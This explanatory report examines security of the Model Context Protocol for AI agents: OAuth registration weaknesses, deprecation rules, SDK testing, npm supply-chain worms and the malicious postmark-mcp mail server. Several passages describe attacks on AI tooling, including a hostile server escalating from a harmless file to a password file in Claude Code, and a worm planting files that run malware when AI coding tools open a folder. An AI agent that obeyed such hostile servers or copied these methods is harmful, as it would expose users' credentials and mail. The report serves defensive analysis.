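The 96.6% figure covers only servers with Dynamic Client Registration, because registering by hand with each of the other 1,310 OAuth servers would have taken the researchers too long. They also excluded 316 servers with strict company access controls, which are probably better protected than average, and the search engines miss servers on private networks. The study shows that open registration is usually unsafe, but not that 96.6% of all MCP servers have the problem.

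It is also debatable whether those 114 developers made a mistake. Dynamic Client Registration is meant to accept clients that nobody has approved in advance, and MCP recommended it from March to November 2025. Zhou and colleagues propose that authorization servers accept only callback addresses on an approved list. That would stop the attack, but also lock a new assistant out of each server until that server's operator approved it.

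They also recommend moving to Client ID Metadata Documents, which would stop an attacker from passing off their own callback address as a known assistant's. An attacker could still publish one on their own domain under a plausible name, and it would pass every automatic check. MCP now requires authorization servers that use these documents to show the callback address's domain when asking for approval, so the final check depends on a worker reading it.

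### Which mistakes did MCP repeat?

MCP's maintainers avoided the worst problems of OAuth 2.0, published in 2012. They used existing standards instead of inventing their own login, and started from OAuth 2.1, so the protocol never included the implicit and password grants. They also made one side of the connection enforce some rules on the other. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a client MUST refuse to log in through an authorization server that does not advertise PKCE. MCP servers MUST also reject tokens meant for other servers and MUST NOT pass a client's token on to another service.

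Recommending open registration repeated an old mistake by making connecting easy and leaving the safeguards to each implementer. Reversing it will take time because Model Context Protocol's maintainers have promised to wait at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. Making the issuer field optional on the server side was a similar choice, but easier to justify because suddenly requiring it would have broken working logins.

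But the PKCE results suggest that optional rules are only part of the problem. In the study, 81 of the 119 servers accepted a login without PKCE or with a weak form of it. Zhou and colleagues propose making PKCE enforcement a MUST, but these servers were in effect already breaking one. MCP requires authorization servers to implement OAuth 2.1, and the OAuth 2.1 draft requires them to enforce PKCE in nearly all cases.

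A requirement marked MUST needs a test for compliance, and MCP has no equivalent of FAPI's certification for authorization servers. MCP's conformance tests score the official SDKs, but the authorization server is often a separate product, and the specification treats how it works internally as out of scope. The project could write a stricter profile for servers that reach private accounts, which would require the issuer field and ban open registration. It could also publish a test that sends the same faulty requests Zhou and colleagues sent. A server that only reports the weather could still run without a login. Assistant makers could then refuse to connect a mailbox if its authorization server had not passed the test.

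## How does a new security rule reach systems already in use?

When MCP's maintainers released the July 2026 specification, the servers already on the internet kept working as before. To follow the new login rules, the mail company has to update its code, test it with the assistants its customers use, and probably keep the old behaviour for assistants that have not changed yet. The company may well decide to delay this work.

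### Why an operator puts it off

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish practical from economic obstacles to adding security later. The practical obstacles include the computing time that new checks take, interruptions to service, and the need to stay compatible with older systems. That compatibility can be dangerous, because an attacker may exploit the weaker version of a protocol that systems still accept. The economic obstacles arise when the party that pays for a change gets little of the benefit.

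Suppose, with made-up numbers, that fixing a hole in its login would cost the mail company $3,000. If left open, the hole would cause $5,000 in losses over the server's remaining life. The company would bear $1,000 of that in support calls and lost customers, and its users the other $4,000. Fixing the hole would leave the company and its users $2,000 better off in total, but the company itself would be $2,000 worse off.

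Other measures are worth adopting only if enough others adopt them too. Suppose the company could sign its tool descriptions, also for $3,000, and would gain $5,000 if every assistant checked the signatures. If only 20% of its users have assistants that check them, the company gains just $1,000. Signing becomes profitable once that share passes 60%. But the makers of assistants have little reason to add signature checking while few servers sign, so both sides may wait for years.

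### How long the internet took

| Upgrade | What it adds | Standard since | Recent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Encryption of web traffic and proof of a site's identity | 2000 | 95–99% of page visits in Chrome |
| IPv6 | Many more internet addresses than the older IPv4 | 1998 | About 50% of users |
| DNSSEC | Signatures on the directory that turns domain names into addresses | 2005 | Under 10% |
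| RPKI | Signed records of which network may announce a block of addresses | 2012 | About 50% |

Google published the HTTPS figure in October 2025, and Bucknall and colleagues gave the other three, which are rounded, in October 2026. The four figures measure different things, so the comparison is only rough.

IPv6 is mainly an upgrade to addressing, but it shows how incompatibility makes early adoption more expensive. A computer with only an IPv6 address cannot directly reach one with only an IPv4 address, so early adopters had to pay for both. DNSSEC and RPKI, like the signed tool descriptions, work only where the signed data is checked. A domain owner's DNSSEC signature protects only users whose network provider checks it, and a signed RPKI routing record stops false routes only at networks that use it to reject them.

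HTTPS also spread slowly at first. For years it mostly protected payments, because the card industry required it. In 2017, half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default, and most smaller sites did not support HTTPS. Three things happened around that time, and each affected a different part of a website operator's decision about whether to adopt HTTPS.

Let's Encrypt, which opened to the public in December 2015, offered free certificates and automated much of the installation. If a similar tool cut the mail company's cost from $3,000 to $800, the company would fix its login because its own savings of $1,000 would exceed the cost.

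Browser warnings made website operators bear more of the loss. From July 2018, Chrome labelled every HTTP page "Not secure". If a similar warning would drive away customers worth $2,500, the mail company would gain $3,500 from the fix, more than the fix costs.

The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016, whether or not they would benefit, but the order did not apply to other websites.

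The three overlapped, so the overall rise in HTTPS doesn't show how much each contributed. DNSSEC gives some idea of what a mandate does alone. In 2008 the US government ordered its agencies to sign their domains, but most other domain owners still haven't done so. The order of events probably mattered too. If browsers had warned about every HTTP page in 2014, when certificates usually cost money and even experts struggled to install them, people would have seen the warning on most of the web and learned to ignore it.

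### What could do the same for agent protocols

Some tools for checking live servers already exist. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) released Corvus, a free scanner with 34 test modules for MCP servers. In July 2026, Padilla used it on 414 live servers and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, including one that let an outsider send commands to a database. Of the servers scanned, 91.8% did not use OAuth, but this can't be counted as a violation because MCP makes authorization optional.

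| Means | Effect on the operator | How far it exists for MCP |
|---|---|---|
| SDK defaults | Reduce the work of following a rule | The TypeScript, Python, Go and C# SDKs supported the July version on release day |
| Client warnings | Make a weak server lose users | The leading SDKs have to tell developers about outdated features; Bucknall and colleagues propose alerting users to unverified servers |
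| Free scanners | Reduce the cost of finding faults | Corvus is open source |
| Conformance tests | Show where software breaks a rule | Anyone may run the official suite |
| Certification | Gives buyers something to ask for | The project grades its official SDKs; Bucknall and colleagues propose free, automated certification of servers |
| Buyers' requirements | Make a sale depend on the rule | An employer can already limit which servers its staff use |

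Adoption of a protocol feature can stall. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets servers mark who a piece of content is for and how important it is. According to its own November roadmap, most implementers have not adopted these marks and may not know what they are for.

The same roadmap also includes an experiment to generate a complete SDK from the specification and check it against the conformance tests. If that works, developers could get an SDK that implements new rules in their programming language with much less manual work.

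### How MCP retires an old feature

Until 2026, MCP had no fixed procedure for dropping a feature. The maintainers added a way of grouping messages in March 2025 and removed it that June with no notice period. An older transport called HTTP+SSE, meanwhile, stayed "deprecated" with no removal date. At a maintainers' meeting in New York in March 2026, large implementers called indefinite support for past versions "corrosive tech debt".

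The deprecation policy that Model Context Protocol then adopted works like this:

1. Someone proposes to deprecate a feature and gives a reason: something else has replaced it, it carries a risk that nobody can fix in place, or hardly anyone uses it. The proposal has to explain how users should migrate, and any replacement must already be in the specification or arrive in the same release.
2. The feature becomes Deprecated when the release containing the decision comes out. A window of at least twelve months starts that day.
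3. The best-supported SDKs MUST mark the feature as deprecated in their next release, and SHOULD warn a developer whose program uses it.
4. In the first release after the window ends, the core maintainers may remove the feature. They do not need a second proposal, and they may also leave the feature in place.

Removing a deprecated feature can take longer than twelve months because it requires a new release. Under Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026), new versions will generally appear on the last Tuesday of March and September. Dynamic Client Registration, the open registration that caused so much trouble in the OAuth tests, became Deprecated on 28 July 2026. The first regular release after its twelve-month window ends is due on 28 September 2027, fourteen months after deprecation. If a feature were deprecated on 30 March 2027, its window would end on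 30 March 2028, two days after that month's last Tuesday. On a strict reading, it would then remain until September 2028, eighteen months after deprecation.

The core maintainers can shorten the window to ninety days for an active security risk, but only if no other remedy exists and someone has published a security advisory or documented real attacks. Even then, the next regular release could be six months away. Open registration probably would not qualify, because an operator can reduce the risk by restricting callback addresses.

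The policy also has trouble reaching everyone it affects. A developer who neither uses an official SDK nor reads the changelog gets no warning before a feature disappears, because MCP messages carry no deprecation notice. Even careful readers can find conflicting dates, since the policy gives HTTP+SSE a three-month grace period, while Model Context Protocol promised a year in its July announcement.

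### Turning a rule into a test

Conformance tests help because two programmers can read the same sentence differently. Model Context Protocol requires a test for any change to observable behaviour before the change becomes final. It also requires a file that lists every MUST and SHOULD in the proposal, each with either a check or a reason for not having one.

A rule suspending altered tools would be fairly easy to test. The test program could act as a server, change a tool's description after approval, and check whether the client still calls the tool. It could not detect whether the client explained the change clearly to the user. Rules about what a program displays or keeps in its logs can therefore go into the specification without a test. Earlier rules do not need tests added retroactively. A failed SHOULD counts only as a warning, so an SDK can score 100% without following recommendations.

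The scores decide an SDK's grade. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* sets these conditions, among others:

| Condition | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicable tests passed | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
| Support for a new specification | Before its release | Within six months | No commitment |
| Repair of a critical bug | Within 7 days | Within two weeks | No requirement |
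| Failures that may cost it the tier | Any test, for four weeks | More than 20% of tests, for four weeks | None |

Critical bugs include any security flaw rated at least 7 out of 10 on CVSS, a widely used severity scale. The test score leaves out pending and disputed tests, and tests of experimental features.

An official SDK can be far behind on security. According to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*, the PHP SDK passes all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests, and it fails 38 of the 39 scored authorization tests. Its maintainers list these failures openly, and an August 2026 audit put it in Tier 3. A developer who never looks up the tier can still build an assistant with the SDK. SDKs from outside the project have no tier, according to Model Context Protocol's charter for the group that runs the tier system.

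Under these procedures, the rule on altered tools could move quite quickly through the specification and the main SDKs. The maintainers would have to finish the text by mid-January 2027, when the next release closes to new features. Test versions of the Tier 1 SDKs would come out in mid-February, the specification would be published on 30 March, and Tier 2 SDKs would have until the end of September. If the proposal missed the January date, it would wait for the September release. The companies that make assistants and servers have no deadline for adopting the rule.

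### How many servers have moved?

*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) counted 21,643 servers in the public Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry in August, but nobody appears to have published a count of the servers that follow the protocol's July 2026 version. The MCP project would struggle to make one because, as it acknowledges, it has no shared telemetry, meaning no common measurement of what people run.

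The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' tool calls reached 98 times their January level by August. This growth does not show how widely new security rules have been adopted, because the figure includes calls to servers that still follow the 2025 rules as well as calls to updated ones.

A successful connection doesn't show that a server has adopted the new version either. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, GitHub observed that the four Tier 1 SDKs had kept backward compatibility, so most server authors could stay connected without changing anything. The foundation explains in its migration advice that a company's server often has to support both versions if the company doesn't control every client. Some clients also support both. One toolkit the foundation describes tries the July version first and falls back to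 the older opening exchange if it has to.

Falling back keeps the office worker's mail available, but if a client drops its newer security checks whenever a server reports an older protocol version, a hostile server can report one to get the weaker rules. A client can avoid this by keeping the checks that do not depend on the message format, such as the issuer check, whichever version it uses.

Many old servers will never need to upgrade, because they disappear. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the share of working remote servers in its sample fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. Padilla confirmed 464 servers in one scan and could not find 41.6% of them about three days later, though some may only have been offline temporarily. With this much turnover, a safer default in the SDKs could change much of the population through new servers alone. It would do less for servers with paying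 customers and years of accumulated mail, which are probably the most likely to last.

### Rules set by the employer

Without waiting for any of this, an employer can keep a private list of approved servers and send its agents' traffic through a gateway, a program between the agents and the servers that decides which requests may pass. If the office worker's assistant tries to call `search_mail` and `send_mail`, the gateway might allow the first, block the second, and record both. It could also hold back any tool whose description changes, even if MCP never requires clients to do so.

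The headers that the July version requires make this easier because they include the tool's name. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that GitHub stopped inspecting the body of every request for this reason. But a gateway that reads only the tool's name does not have the recipient's address, so it can block all outgoing email but cannot allow only messages to colleagues.

A gateway can also connect clients and servers that use different versions of the protocol. The vendor's post *MCP 2026-07-28 Support in AISIX AI Gateway* describes a product that lets an old client call a server that accepts only the July version, and lets a new client call a server that never upgraded. The employer can then tighten its own rules without waiting for suppliers. But a supplier with an outdated server also keeps its customers, so it has one less reason to update.

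Private lists also go out of date. *MCP Just Handed You a Deprecation Policy. Steal It* (Nwodo, 2026) describes companies that add a tool for a demonstration, later add a better one, and leave the first running. Nobody owns the old tool or tracks its version, and agents may keep calling it and getting slightly wrong answers. Nwodo recommends that companies copy MCP's policy by giving each tool a named owner, a recorded version and a published end date.

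A gateway cannot monitor what the mail company does with messages after its server has handled a request. A network gateway also misses messages between the assistant and a local server on the worker's laptop, because they stay inside the machine. The employer's gateway protects only systems the employer controls, so it does not cover the worker's personal assistant at home, or a freelancer or small firm with nobody to run a gateway. Those people benefit only if a large customer makes the mail company fix its server, because the fix protects everyone who uses it.

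### What a year's notice costs

The twelve-month window gives developers time to move without cutting anyone off. The maintainers chose it partly because it spans at least two six-month cycles, one for SDK authors to support the migration and one for everyone else to migrate. A shorter window might achieve less than it seems to, because removing a feature from the specification does not switch it off on any server, and SDKs may keep supporting it for earlier versions. If the maintainers had dropped open registration after ninety days, some operators would have stayed on the 2025 rules and missed the other improvements too.

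The delay is unusually harmful for open registration. The attacker registers a separate client, so it makes no difference how the worker's assistant registers. Even if nine out of ten assistants moved to the safer method, the attack would work as well as before. It stops only when the mail company refuses registrations from strangers, which would also cut off customers whose assistants still register that way. The company therefore has to wait until every assistant it is unwilling to lose has switched.

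A year's notice is reasonable for MCP's old logging feature, which the July release also deprecated, but too long for open registration. The maintainers have recommended the replacement since November 2025, so by September 2027 developers will have had 22 months to adopt it. The makers of the main assistants could shorten the wait without changing the policy by using the safer method wherever a server offers it and announcing a date when they will stop using open registration. A company that did this alone might lose users to a rival that still connected to every server, so the companies have good reason to agree on one date. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all have seats on the AAIF's board and could set the date there.

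## What can a package registry secure?

A package registry can refuse to distribute an insecure MCP server, while MCP's maintainers cannot withdraw one. Many local MCP servers are packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, has owned npm since 2020. npm has had a series of public failures since 2016, and its operators have tightened the rules after most of them.

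### How npm distributes code

Anyone with an account can publish on npm, and nobody has to read the code first. A package is a folder of code with a file that gives its name, its version, the other packages it needs (its dependencies) and any commands to run during installation. A name without a prefix goes to whoever claims it first, but only the account that owns a prefix such as `@qlik/` can publish under it.

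Version numbers have three parts. By convention, a new last number means a repair, a new middle number means an added feature, and a new first number means that older programs may break. A developer who asks for `^2.1.0` will accept 2.1.1 or 2.9.0, but not 3.0.0. An installation then works like this:

1. npm finds the newest version in the range the developer asked for.
2. It reads that version's dependencies, then their dependencies, until it has a complete list. The list often runs to hundreds of packages.
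3. It downloads them and normally records the exact versions in a lockfile, so later installations can use the same code until someone updates it.
4. Until July 2026, it also ran the packages' install scripts by default, with the developer's own permissions. Some packages need such a script to compile code for the machine.

Suppose that 200 packages depend on one small package, and that each of the 200 is used in 1,000 projects. A single release of the small package could reach up to 200,000 projects, and most of their developers would never have heard of its author. An attacker who takes over the author's account doesn't need to persuade any of them to install the malicious release. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that in one attack in May 2026 the attacker moved a package from version 2.2.0 to 2.4.0, so that any project that accepts any version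 2 release would pick up the malware at its next fresh installation.

### left-pad and the right to withdraw

npm's first famous failure began with a dispute over a package name and involved no malware. In March 2016 npm gave the name `kik` to the messaging company Kik, over the objections of Azer Koçulu, the programmer who held it. On 22 March Koçulu withdrew all of his packages, more than 250 of them, in protest. One was left-pad, eleven lines of code that add spaces to the start of a piece of text. Thousands of projects depended on it, mostly through other packages, and their builds began to fail.

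Another developer published a working replacement within about ten minutes, but numbered it 1.0.0, and many projects required exactly version 0.0.3. npm restored the original about two and a half hours after it disappeared.

A week later npm restricted withdrawals. Under the current rules, an author can withdraw a new package within 72 hours of publishing it, provided no other package on npm depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. The restriction protects availability and reduces the number of well-known names that become available for strangers to claim.

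### event-stream and the new maintainer

In 2018 Dominic Tarr gave control of event-stream, a package he no longer used, to a volunteer who had offered to maintain it. The package had well over a million downloads a week. On 9 September the new maintainer added a dependency that was harmless at first. On 5 October the dependency gained code that activated only inside Copay, a bitcoin wallet, where it tried to steal the keys to large balances.

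A user reported the suspicious code on 20 November, and npm removed it on 26 November, 52 days after it appeared. The code did nothing on the machines of everyone else who installed it, which helps explain why it took so long to find.

npm had offered two-factor login, which requires a code or device as well as a password, since 2017. It made this compulsory for maintainers of the most popular packages during 2022, after attackers had taken over several accounts. The requirement would not have stopped the attack on event-stream. The attacker was logging in to their own account, with rights that the previous owner had given them.

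### Stolen accounts and a worm in 2025

On 8 September 2025 a maintainer entered login details on a fake npm page. The maintainer used two-factor login, but the page collected the code as well as the password. The attacker then used the account to publish malicious versions of 18 packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week, according to United Nations University's *The Largest npm Supply Chain Attack*. The added code tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments. Decipher's *GitHub aims to improve npm security after malware campaigns* (2025) reported that the maintainers noticed within hours and that wallets linked to the attack held only a couple of hundred dollars.

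Within about a week, a worm called Shai-Hulud appeared. It searched each infected machine for passwords and tokens. If it found an npm token with publishing rights, it added itself to the other packages the token's owner controlled. By 22 September, GitHub had removed more than 500 compromised packages, and a larger wave followed in November.

The worm depended on tokens that developers had stored on their machines, some of which never expired. npm responded by limiting new publishing tokens to 90 days and cancelling all its older "classic" tokens in December. It also urged developers to adopt trusted publishing, introduced that July, which needs no stored token. The package's owner tells npm which automated build may publish it. When the build runs, the service hosting it issues a signed statement identifying the project and build. npm checks the statement against the owner's instructions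 and, if they match, gives the build permission to publish for a few minutes.

npm also supports provenance records, signed statements of which source code and which build produced a package. They let a user detect a version that someone uploaded by hand from an unknown machine. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) promised more that December, including tools to move hundreds of packages to trusted publishing at once and a review period before a release goes live.

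### The attacks of 2026

In 2026 attackers took over the builds themselves.

| Date | How the attacker got in | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May | Weaknesses in the automated build of TanStack, a family of web development tools | 84 hostile releases in six minutes, 373 by the end of the day |
| 19 May | The account of a maintainer of @antv, a family of charting tools | 639 hostile releases in about an hour |
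| 1 June | A Red Hat employee's GitHub account | At least 32 packages |
| 4 August | The GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a data storage library | 2,212 hostile releases of 444 packages in under four hours |

The first three rows come from Unit 42, and the last comes from *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), an analysis for the security company StepSecurity. The TanStack attacker got code into the project's build and took the short-lived permission from the machine's memory, so they didn't need to steal a maintainer's password. TanStack's own tests failed and its publishing step never ran, but npm still received 84 packages with valid provenance.

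The August attack, ChainDrop, was the largest of the four. Likhith reconstructed its first hours. The attacker put hostile code into keyv's repository, and the project's normal release process published it at 09:35, with valid provenance. The first public warning came at 10:17. npm began removing packages at 10:39 and restored keyv to a safe version at about 11:15, about 100 minutes after the hostile release. Hostile versions of at least two other packages were still available that evening.

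*Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, 2026) reported that the affected packages had a combined two billion downloads a month. The per-package figures in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) suggest that three of the 444 packages account for more than 80% of those downloads.

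Two billion also greatly overstates the number of infections. At its usual rate, npm would have served about 1.5 million copies of keyv in those 100 minutes. But the hostile release was 6.0.0 and the previous safe one was 5.6.0, so a project that accepted only version 5 would not have received it. Projects that installed from an existing lockfile were also safe. The hostile release of flat-cache, another of the three, was more dangerous because it was numbered like a routine fix and would have fallen within the version range that many projects accepted.

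ChainDrop also reached people who had installed nothing. According to The Next Web's *A worm tore through npm by making the malware look perfectly legitimate*, it could add settings files to a victim's repositories, and those files ran the malware when someone opened the folder in certain AI coding tools. npm cannot remove the files because they are not stored on npm.

### What npm changed in 2026

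GitHub has described most of this year's changes as ways to block particular steps in these attacks. *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026) and *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (The Hacker News, 2026) cover some of the other changes.

| Date | Change | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| May | Staged publishing: a release waits until a maintainer approves it with two-factor login | Maintainers have to opt in |
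| June | Important accounts cannot publish for 72 hours after an email change or the use of a recovery code | An attacker who changes neither |
| 8 July | npm version 12 no longer runs install scripts unless the developer has allowed them | Older versions of npm, and hostile code that runs when the program does |
| July | Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, waits three days before proposing a new release | Malware that nobody finds in three days |
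| 28 July | npm scans packages before anyone can install them | Malware the scanner misses |
| October | A trusted-publishing arrangement that nobody has validated expires after 48 hours | A takeover of the correct repository |
| January 2027 (planned) | Tokens that bypass two-factor login can no longer publish directly | A takeover of a trusted build |

The January change could do the most against worms. Microsoft found that ChainDrop checked whether each stolen npm token could publish without two-factor login. By Likhith's count, 433 of the 444 packages were infected in the second, automated wave, which used stolen credentials. If no token had been able to publish without two-factor login, most of that wave might have failed. The change would not have protected keyv itself. Staged publishing probably would have, if the attacker had only the maintainer's GitHub account and could not approve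 the release on npm.

In the meantime, developers can choose tokens that can submit releases for approval but not publish them directly. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) warns that these tokens still allow other actions, including changing which existing version npm offers as the latest. A thief could use one to direct new users to an older version with a known flaw.

npm, which millions of developers use, turned off install scripts by default on about a month's notice. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced the change on 9 June, and npm released version 12 on 8 July. MCP's maintainers normally allow at least twelve months before they remove a feature. The comparison is a little unfair, since developers can stay on an older npm indefinitely, and version 12 skips a blocked script with a warning and completes the installation. Even so,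 npm quickly made the safe behaviour the default while letting developers approve the scripts they needed. OX Security had asked for much the same thing when it proposed a "dangerous mode" for launching local MCP servers.

npm's malware scanner has a weaker record. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) says that a scan typically takes about five minutes, after which npm may publish the package, hold it for human review, or block it. A publisher may be able to appeal. Because security tools can look like malware to a scanner, their authors have to declare what the tools do and publish with two-factor login.

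ChainDrop came a week after that announcement, and its packages still became installable. In September, Woollacott (2026) reported in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that four packages had passed the scan carrying a worm identical to the one in May's @antv attack. Security companies had published the worm's fingerprint months before. New malware is hard to recognise, but an exact copy of old malware should be the easiest case for any scanner. Aikido, the security firm that found the copy, sells a competing way to detect malware, but that doesn't change the fact that the scan missed it.

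There is also little evidence yet of how well the other changes have worked. GitHub's account of them gives no figures for how many maintainers use trusted or staged publishing, or how many attacks the changes have stopped. The attacks have continued, but attackers have also become more capable, and the source code of one version of the worm has been public since May.

### What the MCP Registry stores

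The MCP project opened its own registry on 8 September 2025, the day of the first npm takeover described above. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes a catalogue whose entries give each server's name and description, where to find it and how to start it. The registry holds no code. A local server's entry usually points to a package on npm or a similar registry, and a remote server's entry points to a web address. In July 2026 the project still called the catalogue a preview and warned that it might reset the data.

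The Registry's main security check is on names. Suppose the mail company in the earlier examples owns `examplemail.com` and wants to list a local server:

1. The company proves that it controls the domain by adding a record to the domain's settings or a file to its website. A developer without a domain can log in with a GitHub account and use a name based on that account.
2. It submits an entry under a name that starts with `com.examplemail/`, pointing to its package on npm.
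3. The Registry opens the package and looks for a field called `mcpName`. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* requires this to match the name in the entry.

Step 3 prevents a stranger from listing the mail company's package as their own, because only someone who can publish the package can add the field. Together the checks show that whoever published the entry controlled both the domain and the package. This is better than how npm treats plain names, since anybody could have claimed `examplemail-mcp` before the company did.

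Proof of ownership can go out of date. According to the project's documentation on pkg.go.dev, the Registry checks ownership when someone publishes. If the mail company closes and its domain expires, whoever buys the domain next can pass the same check and publish a new version under the old name. npm had a similar problem this autumn. The Hacker News reported that more than 1,500 packages could be hijacked because their trusted-publishing arrangements relied on repository names that someone else could claim.

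### What it leaves to others

The Registry leaves scanning servers for malware and security flaws to npm and the other package registries, and to the marketplaces that copy its entries and present them to users. It advises makers of AI applications to go through one of these marketplaces instead of using the Registry directly.

Relying on a package registry to scan servers works to some extent for local ones, since npm now scans new packages. A remote server has no package for npm to scan. Unless a marketplace tests it, nobody involved in distributing it has checked anything except its name and address.

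Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers will remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that do not work, but they will not remove a server for having security vulnerabilities. A server with an unintentional flaw that lets anyone on the internet read a company's database could therefore stay listed.

Anyone can report a bad server, and under the launch post by Model Context Protocol (2025), maintainers could block entries and remove them later. Maintainers normally remove an entry by marking it "deleted", which leaves it readable. The project suggests that marketplaces check for changes about once an hour, but it says only that they "may prefer" to drop a deleted server. Marking an entry as deleted also doesn't affect copies already on users' machines.

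The project has put off stricter limits on how fast people can publish, automated spam detection, and better ways for users to report servers, but is still considering them. According to its Model Context Protocol charter, the working group in charge has ruled out hosting code and choosing between servers for users.

A small volunteer team could not easily do much more. gentic.news reported 9,652 servers in the Registry in May 2026, less than half of what *Same Name, Different Server* counted in August. The two may have counted differently, but either number is far more than a few maintainers could inspect by hand. Many servers are not in the Registry. A study cited by Bucknall and colleagues had found more than 70,000 possible MCP servers by February.

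### The mail server that copied every message

Companies use Postmark to send email. In September 2025, a developer with no connection to Postmark published an npm package called postmark-mcp, which let an AI assistant send mail through a Postmark account. The name was available because Postmark had not published its own MCP server on npm.

The first fifteen versions of the Postmark-MCP package worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added one line that secretly copied every email to the developer's address. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the hostile version to 17 September. By those dates, the package had a track record of only two days, though a user who saw a version number like 1.0.15 could easily have assumed a longer one.

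The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third party* reported that Koi, a security company, found the extra line and contacted the developer, who deleted the package. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public malware database, listed the package on 26 September, nine days after the hostile release. Installed copies kept copying mail until their users removed them. Koi estimated that thousands of emails were stolen. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week, so its reach was tiny compared with that of the npm worms.

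This was a change after approval, and few of npm's recent reforms would have stopped it. The developer owned the account, so two-factor login and staged publishing would have let the release through. A provenance record would have correctly shown the package's origin. The hostile line was not in an install script, and a scanner could easily have missed it because legitimate mail software routinely adds hidden recipients. A three-day wait would have ended well before the database entry appeared.

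The MCP Registry's name check would have helped a careful user. The developer could have listed the package under a GitHub account name, but not under Postmark's domain, so a marketplace that displayed the full name would have shown that Postmark was not the publisher. But if Postmark had published the server and one of its employees had added the hostile line, the server would have passed the check. Pinning the package to version 1.0.15 would have protected users in both cases, since that version did not contain the line.

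### What the surveys of MCP servers measure

In September 2026 OX Security, which sells security products, published an analysis of 15,465 MCP servers listed in the official Registry, GitHub's own MCP registry and the marketplace of the coding assistant Cline. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OX extracted 5,095 different hostnames from the listings and looked up where each one led. Nearly 16% led to machines outside the United States, including in Russia and China. Just over 100, or more than 2%, led nowhere, and some of those names were for sale.

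The expired names are the more serious finding. Anyone who buys one could answer requests meant for the old server and receive whatever an assistant sends to it. The 16% is harder to interpret. A company that must keep data in one country needs to know where its servers are, but for a German company, the servers in the other 84% may be the problem. A server's location also doesn't show how well its owner protects it.

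OX also ran an experiment with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. A hostile server asked to read a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then asked for a file of passwords and got it without the user being asked again. Anthropic replied that this was the documented behaviour. No registry could change this, because the host determines how broad an approval it offers.

Other surveys have tried to judge the servers themselves. Muncaster mentions one by Backslash Security from June 2025. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) compares the results of Schipper's own scanner with those of *Rethinking MCP Security*, an academic study published in July.

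| Survey | Servers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backslash Security, June 2025 | About 7,000 | About 70 had severe flaws (1%); hundreds were open to anyone on the same local network |
| *Rethinking MCP Security*, July 2026 | 64,611, of which more than 37,288 ran well enough to test | Existing scanners called 96.89% risky |
| Schipper, September 2026 | 74,101 | 63% fell into the scanner's lowest risk band |

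The surveys' results, which range from 1% to 97%, cannot all measure the same rate of danger, because the surveys used different samples and counted different things. A server that can delete files is risky in one sense even if its code is perfect, because an agent might delete the wrong ones. The academic researchers concluded that the scanners' signals were unreliable. Schipper, who runs one of these scanners, argues that most of what scanners report is guesswork and that they rarely indicate when nobody has read the source code.

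The July study is the best of these on the reliability of the scanners, because it ran many of the servers instead of relying on their descriptions. Based on its figures, a marketplace that refused every server a scanner marked as risky would have almost nothing left to list. Narrower measurements are more useful for judging the safety of the servers, such as Zhou and colleagues' count of servers that have no login, which anyone can repeat.

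### A name is not a safety check

A valid provenance record for keyv 6.0.0 was accurate, and so was the record of who owned postmark-mcp. Both showed where the code came from. That information helps guard against impostors, gives investigators a starting point, and lets a company block a publisher it no longer trusts. But a signature cannot show whether the code will do what the user wants.

If an assistant puts a green tick beside a server to show that the publisher controls its domain, many users will think somebody has tested the server. The label "Published by the owner of examplemail.com" would be longer but harder to misread.

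Registries are better placed to act quickly. Within two hours, npm had started removing ChainDrop's packages so that nobody else could install them, which no specification could have done. A short waiting period before installing new releases makes such removals more effective, provided somebody examines the releases during that time. StepSecurity's system flagged ChainDrop's releases within minutes, so this protection doesn't depend on some users being infected first.

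The MCP Registry could adopt some of this with little effort. It could recheck domains regularly and suspend entries whose owners no longer control their domains. It could also ask marketplaces and hosts to disconnect any server that the Registry's maintainers had removed as malware, instead of leaving the response to each marketplace. The project's rules for hosts would have to support that, because the Registry has no connection to the user's machine.

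Neither measure would give much protection if a remote server's operator made a harmful change to it. On npm, changing a package's behaviour requires a new release, which npm can scan, delay or withdraw. The operator of a remote server can change its behaviour without a new release or any change to its entry in the Registry.

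## What does review before listing catch, and what does it cost?

The companies behind the main AI assistants review MCP servers before listing them in their directories, and can reject them. Browser and phone makers have reviewed third-party software in a similar way for more than fifteen years. Their records are the best available evidence of what this kind of review catches and the burden it places on developers.

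### Browser extensions act with the user's access

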